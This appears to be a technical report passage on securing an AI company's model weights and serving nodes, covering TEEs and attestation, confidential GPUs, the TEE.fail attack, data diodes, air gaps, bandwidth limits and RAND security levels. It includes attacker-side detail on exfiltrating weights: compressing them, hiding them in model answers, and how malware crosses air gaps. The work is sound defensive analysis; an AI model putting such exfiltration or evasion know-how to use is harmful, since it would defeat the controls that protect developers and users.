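A signed container runs on an operating system, and often a hypervisor, that can read and change its memory. An intruder who takes over the operating system of one of the example company's nodes can copy the weights out of memory, read users' prompts or turn off a safety check in a running program, all without invalidating the container's signature.

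Control processes have the same weakness. The company can give the key service its own server, account and administrators, but whoever controls that server's kernel can read the keys while the service is using them.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware protects from all other software, including the operating system. On servers, it is usually a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential virtual machine. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. The hypervisor can still start the virtual machine, slow it down or turn it off, but it can read the memory only in encrypted form.

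A GPU needs an AI model's weights in readable form while it computes, so protecting only the CPU is not enough. NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its GPUs with the H100. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The GPU's driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine and sets up secret keys with the GPU. The two then encrypt the data they exchange, because the host can observe the connections between them. Inside the GPU, a firewall keeps the host out of the protected memory.

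For accelerators without such a mode, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a weaker method, in which the processor or hypervisor lets only the TEE use the accelerator. The paper calls this method "not airtight" because the data travels to the accelerator unencrypted.

NVIDIA's designers assume that an attacker may control the host's operating system, hypervisor and baseboard management controller. The design does not guarantee availability, because anyone who controls the host can turn the machine off.

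### Attestation, from start-up to the key

A TEE protects whatever program is inside it, even a malicious one. The company therefore keeps the model encrypted in storage and gives a node the key only after the node has proved what software it loaded. This proof is called attestation:

1. **Measured start.** As the confidential virtual machine starts, the hardware calculates hashes of the software it loads. Programs inside the virtual machine cannot replace these measurements with others.
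2. **Signed report.** The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys and asks the processor for a report. The report contains the measurements, the new public key and a random number from the key service, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The processor signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The GPU signs a report of its own, using keys that derive from a secret built into the chip.
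3. **Comparison.** The key service checks both signatures and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. It also checks that the firmware is current and that debugging is off, because a debugger could read the protected memory.
4. **Key release.** If everything matches, the key service encrypts the model's key with the public key from the report. Only the virtual machine that made the report can decrypt it. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted connection.

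An intruder who controls the scheduler can no longer get the key by running a different program under the inference server's name, because that program has the wrong hash.

The measurements have to cover everything that matters. If the virtual machine starts from an approved image and then downloads an unmeasured container, the report doesn't cover the container. The example company should put the safety filter in the measured image too, so that an intruder can't remove it without changing the hash. Filter settings that load later need their own signatures.

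### One altered node

Suppose malware has changed the virtual machine image on node 7, and the node restarts at 02:00. The processor measures the altered image and signs a report with a hash that is not on the list. The key service does not send the key and alerts the log administrators. Node 7 can fetch the encrypted weights but cannot decrypt them. Its partner, node 8, also stops serving, because each pair shares one copy of the model. The other 19 pairs continue, so the company loses 5 per cent of its capacity.

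The result depends on where the malware is:

| Location of the malware | Does the node get the key? | What the intruder can do |
|---|---|---|
| The virtual machine image, changed before it starts | No | Keep the node out of service |
| The host's operating system or hypervisor | Yes | Stop or slow the virtual machine and observe its timing, but not read its memory directly |
| An approved program, entered through a flaw after it starts | Yes | Read the weights and prompts, and change the answers |
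| A package inside the approved image | Yes | The same |

In the second row, the report describes the virtual machine and not the host because the design assumes that the host is hostile. A company that wants to detect malware on the host needs a separate check of how the host started.

An intruder who used the deployment service to alter all 40 nodes would cause a complete outage as the nodes restarted. An outage is still better than unknowingly serving from an altered system for months, but the company would need a clean image ready to restore.

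A running node does not need to ask for the key again, so its start-up check may be weeks old. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous attestation, with logs that reveal tampering. If the measurements cover only what the node loaded at start-up, repeating the check would not expose an intruder who exploited a flaw in an approved program. Regular restarts would remove malware that exists only in memory, but the intruder could return through the same flaw.

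### The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic

Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, worked with Anthropic on a reference design for running models in TEEs. It has three parts: the service that runs the model, a procedure for encrypting the model beforehand, and an environment for building the software that goes inside the TEE.

A loader on the ordinary host starts the TEE and passes messages to and from it through a single channel. The software inside the TEE contains no secrets, so the model's owner, the cloud provider and the users can all inspect it. It receives the encrypted weights and obtains the key through attestation. It must use the weights only to answer requests. One image can load many models, so the list of approved hashes does not have to change with every new model.

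Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to keep the key:

- **The cloud provider's key service** is the most convenient. However, an intruder with the company's cloud administrator account could edit the access rules and decrypt the weights without going near the TEE.
- **The company's own key service** avoids this dependence on the cloud account. The company has to build it securely and make sure it checks reports correctly, which is difficult.
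- **A key service inside the TEE** never lets the key out. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, which makes this hard to build. According to the paper, RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require it.

The risk in the cloud provider's key service matters most for an attack that starts on the office network. The paper lists a compromised workstation and a leaked token among the ways an intruder could gain permission to change the rules. Attestation adds little if one stolen session is enough to approve a new hash, so the example company should require two people to approve any change to the list of accepted hashes.

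The company also has to remove old hashes, or an intruder can start an approved image with a known flaw, which is called a rollback attack. The paper also suggests connecting the key service only when a model has to load. That would suit a company whose nodes rarely restart, but somebody would have to reconnect the service if a node restarted unexpectedly at night.

The paper sets out principles and risks but does not report a test of a finished system. It also does not cover the security of the connections between accelerators, which the example company must address because its model spans two servers.

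### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to answer requests too demanding for the model on a user's phone or computer. Its servers use Apple's own chips and the same kind of secure start-up as an iPhone.

In the design Apple described at its launch, the user's device checks the server's software. Apple records the measurements of every production release in a public log that only allows additions, and it publishes the software images for researchers to inspect. The device encrypts its request so that only servers running software from that log can read it. If Apple, or an intruder at Apple, put unlisted software on a server, users' devices would not send it anything.

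The servers also have no remote command line for administrators, so malware on an administrator's computer has no login session to these servers to copy. However, engineers cannot sign in to repair a fault. They have to diagnose it from a limited set of logs and publish a new release.

Users still have to trust Apple, which makes the chips, the software and the devices that check the chips. Publishing a software image helps researchers find flaws but does not guarantee that they will. The example company could copy part of the design by removing the sign-in service from its nodes and reinstalling a faulty node's software from a signed image. It would then no longer need the 80 connections from the jump hosts to that service.

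### The pilot by OpenMined, the UK institute and Anthropic

Outside evaluators often want to keep their test questions secret, while developers want to protect their weights. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a trial by the non-profit OpenMined with staff from AISI and Anthropic. Trask and colleagues believed it was the first practical test of the H100's confidential mode for an AI evaluation involving two organisations.

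They used stand-ins for the secret material. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, took the place of Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset took the place of AISI's questions. The TEE ran in Microsoft's cloud on an AMD processor with an H100. The evaluation went as follows:

1. A researcher wrote the test code using invented data with the same format as the real data.
2. Both organisations reviewed the code, approved it and signed it. They could also check the TEE's attestation.
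3. The two organisations sent the model and the questions to the TEE over encrypted connections.
4. The TEE ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down, deleting what remained.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call, but transferring the data, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent nearly all the rest preparing and agreeing on what to run. Participants asked for a simpler way to see that the system was secure, like the padlock in a web browser.

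The pilot shows that two organisations can agree on a program and run it this way. It provides little evidence about speed or security at the scale of a modern model, because GPT-2 fits easily on one GPU. The researcher could see the model's design, which a developer with a secret model might not accept. Trask and colleagues also warn that a larger group of GPUs could leak information through the timing of its messages.

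### How much confidential mode slows a model

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. In Yin and Wang (2026), *The Serialized Bridge*, a large matrix calculation on NVIDIA's B300 ran at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed. The slowdown comes mainly from moving data and commands between the virtual machine and the GPU. Each transfer needs extra preparation, and transfers that would normally overlap have to run one at a time.

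Confidential mode slows software less when the software sends the GPU fewer, larger batches of commands. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a program that sent the GPU about 181 commands in each step of text generation. Confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long, but only 1.04 times as long when the program combined the commands into one.

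The table shows the loss in full serving tests and how many nodes the example company would have to add to its 40 to compensate. The H100 results come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026).

| Test | Hardware | Loss of throughput | Extra nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | Eight B200 GPUs | About 3% | 2 |
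| Wang and colleagues | One H100 GPU | 15% and 17.5% for two models | 8 to 10 |
| Yin and Wang | B300 GPUs | 13% to 27% | 6 to 16 |

The last column rounds up to whole pairs. Wang and colleagues report larger gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because they divide by the lower, confidential rate. Users would also notice a delay, since the average time to the first token rose by 22 and 28 per cent.

The differences seem to depend heavily on software. Asad and Grunseid found penalties of 30 to 40 per cent with standard, untuned software on the B200. Yin and Wang recovered 57 per cent of one loss by changing a single setting, and cut the time to load OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B from 287 seconds to 8.4 by rewriting the loader. Both papers come from companies that sell confidential computing, and most of Yin and Wang's main figures are single runs. Wang and colleagues work for Anonym, a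 company owned by Mozilla, and tested with Secure Boot turned off, so their figures don't describe a fully secured server.

None of these tests covered a model split across several servers, which is how the example company runs its model. Asad and Grunseid say that confidential mode makes traffic between servers harder to handle. The company should therefore measure the overhead on one pair of servers before ordering hardware, and treat the figures in the table as a minimum. It can start with the control processes, which don't use GPUs and so avoid this overhead.

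### An approved program can still have flaws

Attestation identifies the software a node loaded but, like a signature, cannot show that the software is safe. An approved image may contain an undiscovered flaw or malicious code from a compromised build platform.

For this reason, Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise keeping the software inside the TEE small and removing unneeded dependencies. This is difficult for an inference server, which needs Python, PyTorch, drivers and often code supplied with the model. The control processes are smaller, which is another reason to start with them.

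The hardware is also hard for outsiders to judge. NVIDIA keeps much of its confidential mode secret, and Gu and colleagues, researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, had to work out the roles of its components by intercepting messages between them. NVIDIA even named different components as responsible for attestation in a talk and in its patents. In systems with several GPUs, the signed reports also don't cover some parts. Yin and Wang found that a B300 user could not verify the program that manages the switches between GPUs or the routes it had set.

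### Dependence on the host processor

NVIDIA's confidential mode requires a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. That virtual machine has full control over the GPU's configuration, so an intruder who breaks into it can also undermine the GPU's protection.

Thiergart and colleagues write that memory isolation and code checking in NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the processor's TEE, not on the GPU. They consider this a gap between current products and SL5. In their draft, they call for accelerators that control access to their own memory, so that even a host with full privileges cannot override them. They cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not require a trusted host processor. Because such features take years to develop, they advise AI companies to approach chip makers while new hardware is still being planned.

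### Physical attacks and the vendors' replies

The TEE.fail attack, disclosed in October 2025, made this dependence a practical problem. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers attached a device costing under $1,000 to the memory of a fully updated server and observed the encrypted data passing to and from the processor. The encryption produces repeated patterns, which they used to recover the secret key that Intel processors use for attestation. The attack also requires control of the operating system, as Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*.

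The researchers could use the stolen key to sign false reports for software running outside any TEE. They could also pass the GPU check with no protection in place by presenting a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer as their own. They also extracted secrets from a confidential virtual machine on a recent AMD processor.

Intel and AMD replied that their products do not promise to stop attacks that require physical access, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD TEEs*. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the platforms concerned as its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and its Xeon 6 processors. Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that an update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors. Intel later updated its lists of revoked certificates so that checkers with current lists would reject reports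 made with the researchers' key. A checker with an old list may still accept them, and Intel can only revoke keys it knows are stolen.

Malware on an office laptop cannot attach a device to a server in a locked data centre, but an intruder on the network could still make use of the attack. They could extract a key from a server they own and use it to send the example company's key service a false report with an approved hash. The service would release the key to the weights if it accepted any genuine Intel processor, so it should accept only the processors in the company's own 40 nodes. Chuang and colleagues recommend lists of accepted processors, or checks that a machine is in a secure location, and say that several operators have begun to introduce them.

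Some attacks need no physical access. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research claiming that a malicious host can infer sensitive data from a confidential virtual machine by watching its use of shared parts of the processor, such as the cache. Intel says developers can prevent this in programs inside the TEE by following its guidance to avoid memory accesses that depend on secret data. An intruder who controls a node's host could attempt this remotely, so the company running the nodes still has to keep their hosts patched and closed to the office network.

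## Air gaps, one-way links and bandwidth limits

The surest way to keep an intruder on the office network away from a serving node's host is an air gap, meaning no network connection between the two. People then have to carry updates and data across, usually on drives. Two milder measures restrict the connection instead of removing it. A data diode physically limits data to one direction, and a bandwidth limit caps how much data can pass per second.

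| Separation | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Attacks that need a network connection from outside | Malware on drives or new equipment; people with access |
| Data diode pointing inward | Stolen data leaving; replies to an intruder | Malicious code |
| Data diode pointing outward | Commands and code arriving | Stolen data |
| Limit on outgoing bandwidth | Quick theft of very large files | Malicious code; small secrets such as passwords |

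### How a data diode works

A typical data diode is a fibre-optic link with a light source at one end and a light detector at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so no software there can send anything back. A firewall rule that blocks traffic in one direction is weaker, because an intruder who controls the firewall can change the rule.

Most network programs rely on replies. The receiver of a file normally confirms each piece and requests anything missing again, which a diode makes impossible. Each side therefore needs a helper program. The sending program accepts the file and transmits it with extra data for repairing errors, and the receiving program rebuilds the file and checks its hash. If too much data is missing to repair the file, people on the sending side won't know unless someone reports it.

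The example company could put an outward diode between its nodes and the log server. An intruder who took over the log server could read the logs but could not use that connection to attack the nodes.

A model that answers questions needs traffic in both directions. The company could use one diode for prompts and another for answers, but an intruder with programs on both sides could use the pair as an ordinary two-way connection. Separate diodes still make it possible to put a simple checkpoint on each direction. For example, one checkpoint could accept only text prompts below a certain length, while the other limits how fast answers leave.

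### Weight enclaves in the SL5 draft

In their preliminary draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose two boundaries. The outer one surrounds the whole SL5 network, where a company develops, trains and uses its most sensitive models. This network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can include several sites, even offices, if encrypted links join them. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the traffic.

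The weight enclaves are inside this network and hold the weights and the systems that need direct access to them, such as those for training and inference. Each enclave stays within one facility, and no network connects it directly to another enclave. An enclave runs only tested and signed programs, and engineers cannot write and try out code inside it. Research experiments that AI models design and run take place on confined machines in the wider SL5 network.

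Special hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, because an intruder could raise a limit set in software. Anything too large to send at that speed has to leave on an encrypted drive.

Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves air-gapped, but they let programs outside an enclave send requests to the model inside. An enclave's boundary is therefore closer to a very strict gateway than to an air gap, and the real air gap is around the SL5 network. Malware on an office laptop would have to cross that gap on a drive or in an imported file, then get past the enclave's code-signing checks.

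### RAND's design for secure inference data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built facilities for running trained models at SL5. The design divides each facility into strictly separated partitions, uses data diodes to make connections one-way, and uses formally verified protocols for communication between partitions.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program or circuit follows its specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. The specification may still be inadequate. For example, a checkpoint proven to accept only plain text would still let through a prompt written to manipulate the model.

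*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a March 2026 presentation by Comer, who works at RAND, and Young, follows similar reasoning. They started with the losses a data centre has to prevent, listed the steps needed to run it and removed every step and feature they considered unnecessary. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs and few staff on site. Service would be intermittent, and users would have to tolerate delays. They argue that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

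RAND believes its centres could be built today with proven technologies. It also recommends starting detailed design and prototyping, which suggests that the complete system is still untested.

### How long one terabyte takes to leave

A bandwidth limit makes model weights slower to steal because the files are so large. The example company's model is 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it out would take about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

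But the company needs more than 1 megabit a second to serve its users. Suppose each of the 40 nodes produces 2,500 tokens a second and each token takes up 4 bytes as text. Together they produce 400,000 bytes, or 3.2 megabits, a second. If the company sets the limit at 4 megabits a second to leave some room, a thief who can use all of that bandwidth needs about 23 days.

That calculation assumes the thief uses the full 4 megabits a second, which would leave no capacity for customers' answers and soon lead to complaints. A thief who avoided this by using only the spare 0.8 megabits a second would need about 116 days.

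The calculation also leaves out the addressing and formatting data that accompany every message. If the nodes sent each token separately with 100 extra bytes, the service would need about 83 megabits a second, and a thief with that much bandwidth could copy the model in 27 hours. The nodes should therefore send text in larger batches to the gateway, which sits on the other side of the bandwidth limit and can stream the text to users. A service that produces images or speech would need a much higher limit.

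### What compression does to the calculation

The times above assume that the thief does not compress the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tests how far a thief could shrink them. Companies also compress models, but they need the result to run efficiently, while a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training.

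Brown and colleagues' method divides a model's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a shared list of patterns. It then does the same with the remaining errors, up to four times. They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model, to 1.15 bits per weight, then trained it on 1 billion tokens to recover lost accuracy, about 0.01 per cent of the number its developers had used. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by only 1.6 per cent.

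They describe this as 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. Their upper figure of 100-fold is less certain because it is based partly on measurements of how closely the compressed weights of larger models matched the originals, which is weaker evidence than a test of the repaired model.

| Bandwidth available to the thief | No compression | 16-fold | 100-fold |
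|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 50 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 4 megabits a second | 23 days | 35 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 5.8 days | 22 hours |
| 0.8 megabits a second | 116 days | 7.2 days | 28 hours |

Compression helps a thief less if the company already stores its weights at 8 bits each. A method that would shrink 16-bit weights 16-fold would shrink these only eightfold, and stealing the compressed weights at 4 megabits a second would take almost three days.

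The limit is useful mainly because it gives defenders time to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance is 5 per cent, a thief who needs 23 days has about a 31 per cent chance of finishing undetected. If the thief compresses the data 16-fold, the chance of finishing undetected rises to about 93 per cent. A company that relies on a bandwidth limit must therefore be able to detect a theft within hours.

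### Making the thief hide data in answers

A company can also check that everything leaving the serving system looks like a normal answer. A thief then has to open customer accounts and hide pieces of the model in the answers those accounts receive. Brown and colleagues calculate how long the theft would take by dividing the size of the compressed model by the amount of data the thief can hide each day.

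If the thief's accounts receive 1 per cent of the example company's answers and a tenth of each answer can carry hidden data, the thief can extract 3.2 kilobits a second. At that rate, copying the model would take 79 years uncompressed, about five years with 16-fold compression, and about nine and a half months with 100-fold compression. These times depend heavily on strict checks, because an intruder who can send arbitrary data in the right file format can use far more than a tenth of each answer.

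*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends a "One-in-One-out policy", under which every message that leaves an inference server must match an incoming request. Malware on a node could then send data out only if an outside accomplice kept sending requests, and the company could look for suspicious accounts.

Brown and colleagues also tested ways to make weights harder to compress or find. They favour a hidden watermark because it takes few resources and is fairly hard to remove. A watermark helps investigators trace a stolen model but doesn't stop the theft.

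### Compressing the answers

Defenders can use compression too, because shorter answers let the company set a lower bandwidth limit without serving fewer users. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) studied several compression methods in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. Two of the paper's five authors work at Anthropic.

A language model can compress text well because it predicts which words are likely to come next, and likely words can be encoded in fewer bits. Earlier methods of this kind reduced Wikipedia articles to about a tenth of their size. Rinberg and colleagues reduced answers to about 3 per cent of their original size by first having the model rewrite them more briefly.

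If the example company compressed its answers to a tenth of their size, it could lower its limit from 4 megabits to 0.4 megabits a second. Copying the uncompressed model would then take about 231 days, and a thief who compressed it 16-fold would need about 14 days instead of 35 hours. The company would need a second computer beyond the limited link, running the same small model, to restore the text. Computers on both sides of the link would have to do more computation for every answer.

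The most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the protected area drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it. The large model returns one bit for each question, so only 10 bits have to cross the boundary. On problems that the small model got wrong and the large one solved, this method corrected 23 to 72 per cent of the answers in easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent in harder ones.

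Much of that improvement may come from the extra thinking. When the small model answered its own questions, it did almost as well on several tests and better on two. Users would therefore get noticeably weaker answers than they would from the large model directly, which limits the method's usefulness for a commercial service.

### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

Anthropic announced limits on outgoing bandwidth as part of the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement to 22 May 2025. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale, separate from RAND's SL3. The ASL-3 security measures are mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers.

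Anthropic called its bandwidth controls "preliminary". When unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is copying model weights, its security systems can block the traffic. The company expected eventually to set the limits low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before being detected. The announcement did not include a figure for the limits. Anthropic said that introducing them had forced it to find out how data leaves its internal systems, which also helped it detect and respond to attacks.

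*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, from November 2025, cites Anthropic as a company that uses bandwidth limits as a strong guarantee against theft. Anthropic's own description was more modest, since it was still improving the controls and also relied on detection. Anthropic revised its safety policy in 2026 and, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, committed to keep at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Those protections include security controls in general, so the commitment alone does not show how strict the bandwidth limits are now.

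### Why an outgoing limit does not stop malicious code

A limit on outgoing data protects the weights because they are large, but it doesn't stop incoming malicious code, which can be tiny. Even if the company also limited incoming data to 1 megabit a second, a 1-megabyte malicious package would arrive in 8 seconds. The malware could then loosen a safety filter or change the model's answers without sending out more data than usual.

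Small secrets can still leave. A 256-bit encryption key passes through a 4-megabit-per-second limit in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. A company that has made its weights hard to steal therefore still needs to control what it brings in.

In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, outside data goes through these steps:

1. The data arrives in a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems.
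2. Automated scanners examine everything an AI model might read, including training data, prompts, code, settings and images.
3. Data that passes can move inside. Anything suspicious or unclear goes into quarantine.
4. People review all the quarantined data, or a sample if there is too much.
5. The company records which version of the scanner checked each item, so that it can repeat the check when scanners improve.

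The scanners look for malicious programs and for text and images designed to manipulate a model. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers and call for more research. For software, the company can also rely on signatures and independent rebuilds, but it has no comparable test for a document that might contain a hidden attack on the model.

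The example company could receive updates through an inward diode. At 1 gigabit a second, a new 1-terabyte model would arrive in a little over two hours, and a thief could not send anything back through that link. Like package scanners, the machines that scan these updates should hold no valuable credentials.

### How malware crosses an air gap

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, sabotaged equipment at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It entered the plant on a USB drive, according to Ray Kelly of the software company Black Duck, quoted in CPO Magazine. The sabotage did not require copying large files out, so a limit on outgoing data would not have prevented it.

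The security company ESET reviewed 15 years of attacks on air-gapped networks and analysed 17 sets of malware. These were all the sets known at the time, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *ESET analyses malicious frameworks targeting physically isolated networks* (2021). SecurityWeek reports that all 17 used USB drives and attacked only Windows computers. Four of them had appeared in 2020.

*Jumping the air gap* (Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, 2022) distinguishes connected attacks from offline ones. In a connected attack, the malware first infects a computer with internet access. An employee plugs a USB drive into that computer and later carries the drive to the isolated network. The malware collects files there and hides them on the drive, then sends them to the attacker when the drive returns to a connected computer. An offline attack has no connected computer to pass data along, so somebody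 has to collect the data in person.

In a more recent case, TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that a group called GoldenJackal stole information from the air-gapped systems of European governments on at least three occasions. ESET did not establish how the group first got in, but CPO Magazine notes that the security company Kaspersky had earlier seen the group send employees malicious Word documents and fake Skype installers. If the group used the same methods here, the attacks began on ordinary office computers.

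The Windows finding may only reflect what the victims used, so it offers little reassurance to a company whose servers run Linux. ESET also counted only malware that could secretly communicate with its operator across the gap, which excludes malware that enters, changes a setting and sends nothing back. Such malware could still do serious harm in a serving system.

The example company could block USB storage on every machine except one import station and never let a drive leave once it has gone in. This would stop spies from using the drives to carry data out. It would not stop sabotage, so the station still has to check signatures before it passes anything on.

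### What the strictest separation costs

Remote work becomes very difficult. Under the SL5 draft, employees can use the protected network only from specially built rooms without wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and with at least two authorised people present. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that defending AI companies' research ideas against the most capable states could also mean restrictions on travel and communication. Some of the measures might need government support and years of preparation.

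**Training in several places** may become impossible. The computers would have to exchange far more data than an enclave's limit allows, so people would have to carry it on drives. A courier who carries one terabyte a day moves an average of 93 megabits a second, 23 times the example company's limit. But computers that train a model together normally exchange results far more often than once a day. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a form of training that synchronises daily by drive, but they call the idea speculative and ask for better ones. They also leave open whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough.

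**Security updates** take longer to arrive because each one must go through the import process. An air gap makes an unpatched flaw harder to reach from outside, but malware on a drive can still exploit it. ESET's Alexis Dorais-Joncas warns that air gapping does not stop attackers from "preying on outdated systems or poor employee habits". The design by Comer and Young partly addresses this problem because a system with fewer features should have fewer flaws to repair.

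Public services are the hardest to combine with an air gap. The public cannot reach anything on the SL5 network. RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make its centres unsuitable for general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

Thiergart and colleagues reply that the value of the most advanced models will increasingly come from research inside the company. They want AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, and they would keep less sensitive models outside the enclaves. A company could also save bandwidth by removing a model's intermediate reasoning or combining results within an enclave before sending them out. Comer and Young report that security and ease of use can be balanced if engineers consider users' needs from the start.

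These replies are reasonable for a model that only a company's own researchers use. They are less useful to the example company, whose most capable model is also its main product, so it cannot put an air gap around its serving system. It could still limit outgoing bandwidth in hardware, send its logs through a diode and bring in all updates through a separate import station. But the gateway would remain open to the public, and an intruder could try to attack the nodes through it.

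## What standards ask for and what AI developers report

An AI company whose gateway is open to the public can use RAND's scale of Security Levels to help decide how strict its other defences should be. For each level, RAND lists the measures it considers the minimum needed to stop the attackers that level covers. The table shows the measures most relevant to isolation. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it.

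| Level | Network separation | Privileged access | Software integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Commercial network security products | Least privilege; multi-factor login; limits on sharing accounts | Fairly frequent updates; a check of a program's reputation before use |
| SL2 | Guests kept off the work network; encrypted traffic; weights only on servers | Physical security keys and logs for sensitive actions | Frequent updates; a recognised standard for secure development |
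| SL3 | Dedicated devices for weights; a check on each device that joins the network | Approval by several people for sensitive actions; access to weights only through restricted programs | An inventory of all software; frequent comparison with a known clean configuration |
| SL4 | Isolated storage for weights; hardware limits on how fast data leaves | Secure hardware for anyone with access; hardware protection for logs | Only approved programs; SLSA level 3 for all software; confidential computing |
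| SL5 | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use | Supervision of everyone on site; no alternative way to recover keys | Software only from the company itself or an extremely reliable supplier |

RAND's overview does not list separating the office network from the serving system as a separate measure. The closest items are the dedicated devices at SL3 and the isolated storage at SL4. RAND also asks for zero trust from SL1 upward, in increasingly strict versions, and the CISA model it uses to grade zero trust covers segmentation. A company that worries about tampering as well as theft should divide its network before it aims for SL4.

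SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of getting through any one layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 25 per cent with two layers, about 6 per cent with four and 0.4 per cent with eight. This assumes that no single stolen account can turn off several layers.

### How RAND chose the measures

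RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff of leading AI companies, and revised its lists of security measures in repeated consultations. It did not measure how many attacks a company at each level would stop. RAND says the result is not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and expects to correct it over time. A company that has every measure for SL3 therefore has what experts thought it would need against criminal syndicates, but those measures may not stop them.

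The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and their differences over SL3 were fairly small. They disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

Two of the experts' disputes concern measures the example company might consider. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unrealistic. The other dispute was over limits on how fast data can leave. Supporters considered these limits extremely useful and easy to combine with normal service, while opponents considered them ineffective and harmful to legitimate users.

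The experts overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-run basic infrastructure is necessary and that confidential computing would be a major improvement within reach. Without such infrastructure, a security team cannot monitor its systems or add further protections. Confidential computing, however, was not ready for production in 2024.

RAND warns that strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. An attacker who finds a poorly protected copy of the weights does not need to break into the well-protected one. RAND therefore generally advises companies to complete one security level before spending heavily on the next. But it says companies that must reach a high level within a few years should start early on whatever takes longest.

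In 2024, RAND wrote that no company could yet reach SL5. Its August 2026 design for inference data centres is more optimistic, but the two positions are consistent because such centres would be unsuitable for an ordinary commercial service.

### Which documents are binding

RAND's levels have no legal force, and neither do the three more recent American documents.

NIST published SP 800-239, a draft on AI data centres by Guo and Tomlinson, on 27 July 2026. Comments closed on 25 September, and the July draft appears to be the latest version. It analyses threats and gives basic recommendations, intended as groundwork for later security guidelines. It covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power and cooling systems, supply chains and staff to a related project. Private organisations may use it voluntarily. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that AI data centres currently lack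 their own established standards, guidelines and best practices.

**NIST's control overlays.** An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security measures, to one kind of system by selecting, changing and adding measures. NIST is preparing overlays, which it says are voluntary, for five uses of AI, including one for AI developers. It had hoped to publish the first draft for comment early in the US government's 2026 financial year, which began in October 2025. As of 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. The outline is for the predictive AI overlay, not the one for AI developers, which would matter most to the example company. The project had just been renamed because an executive order of 29 September directed US agencies to write "Super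 Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

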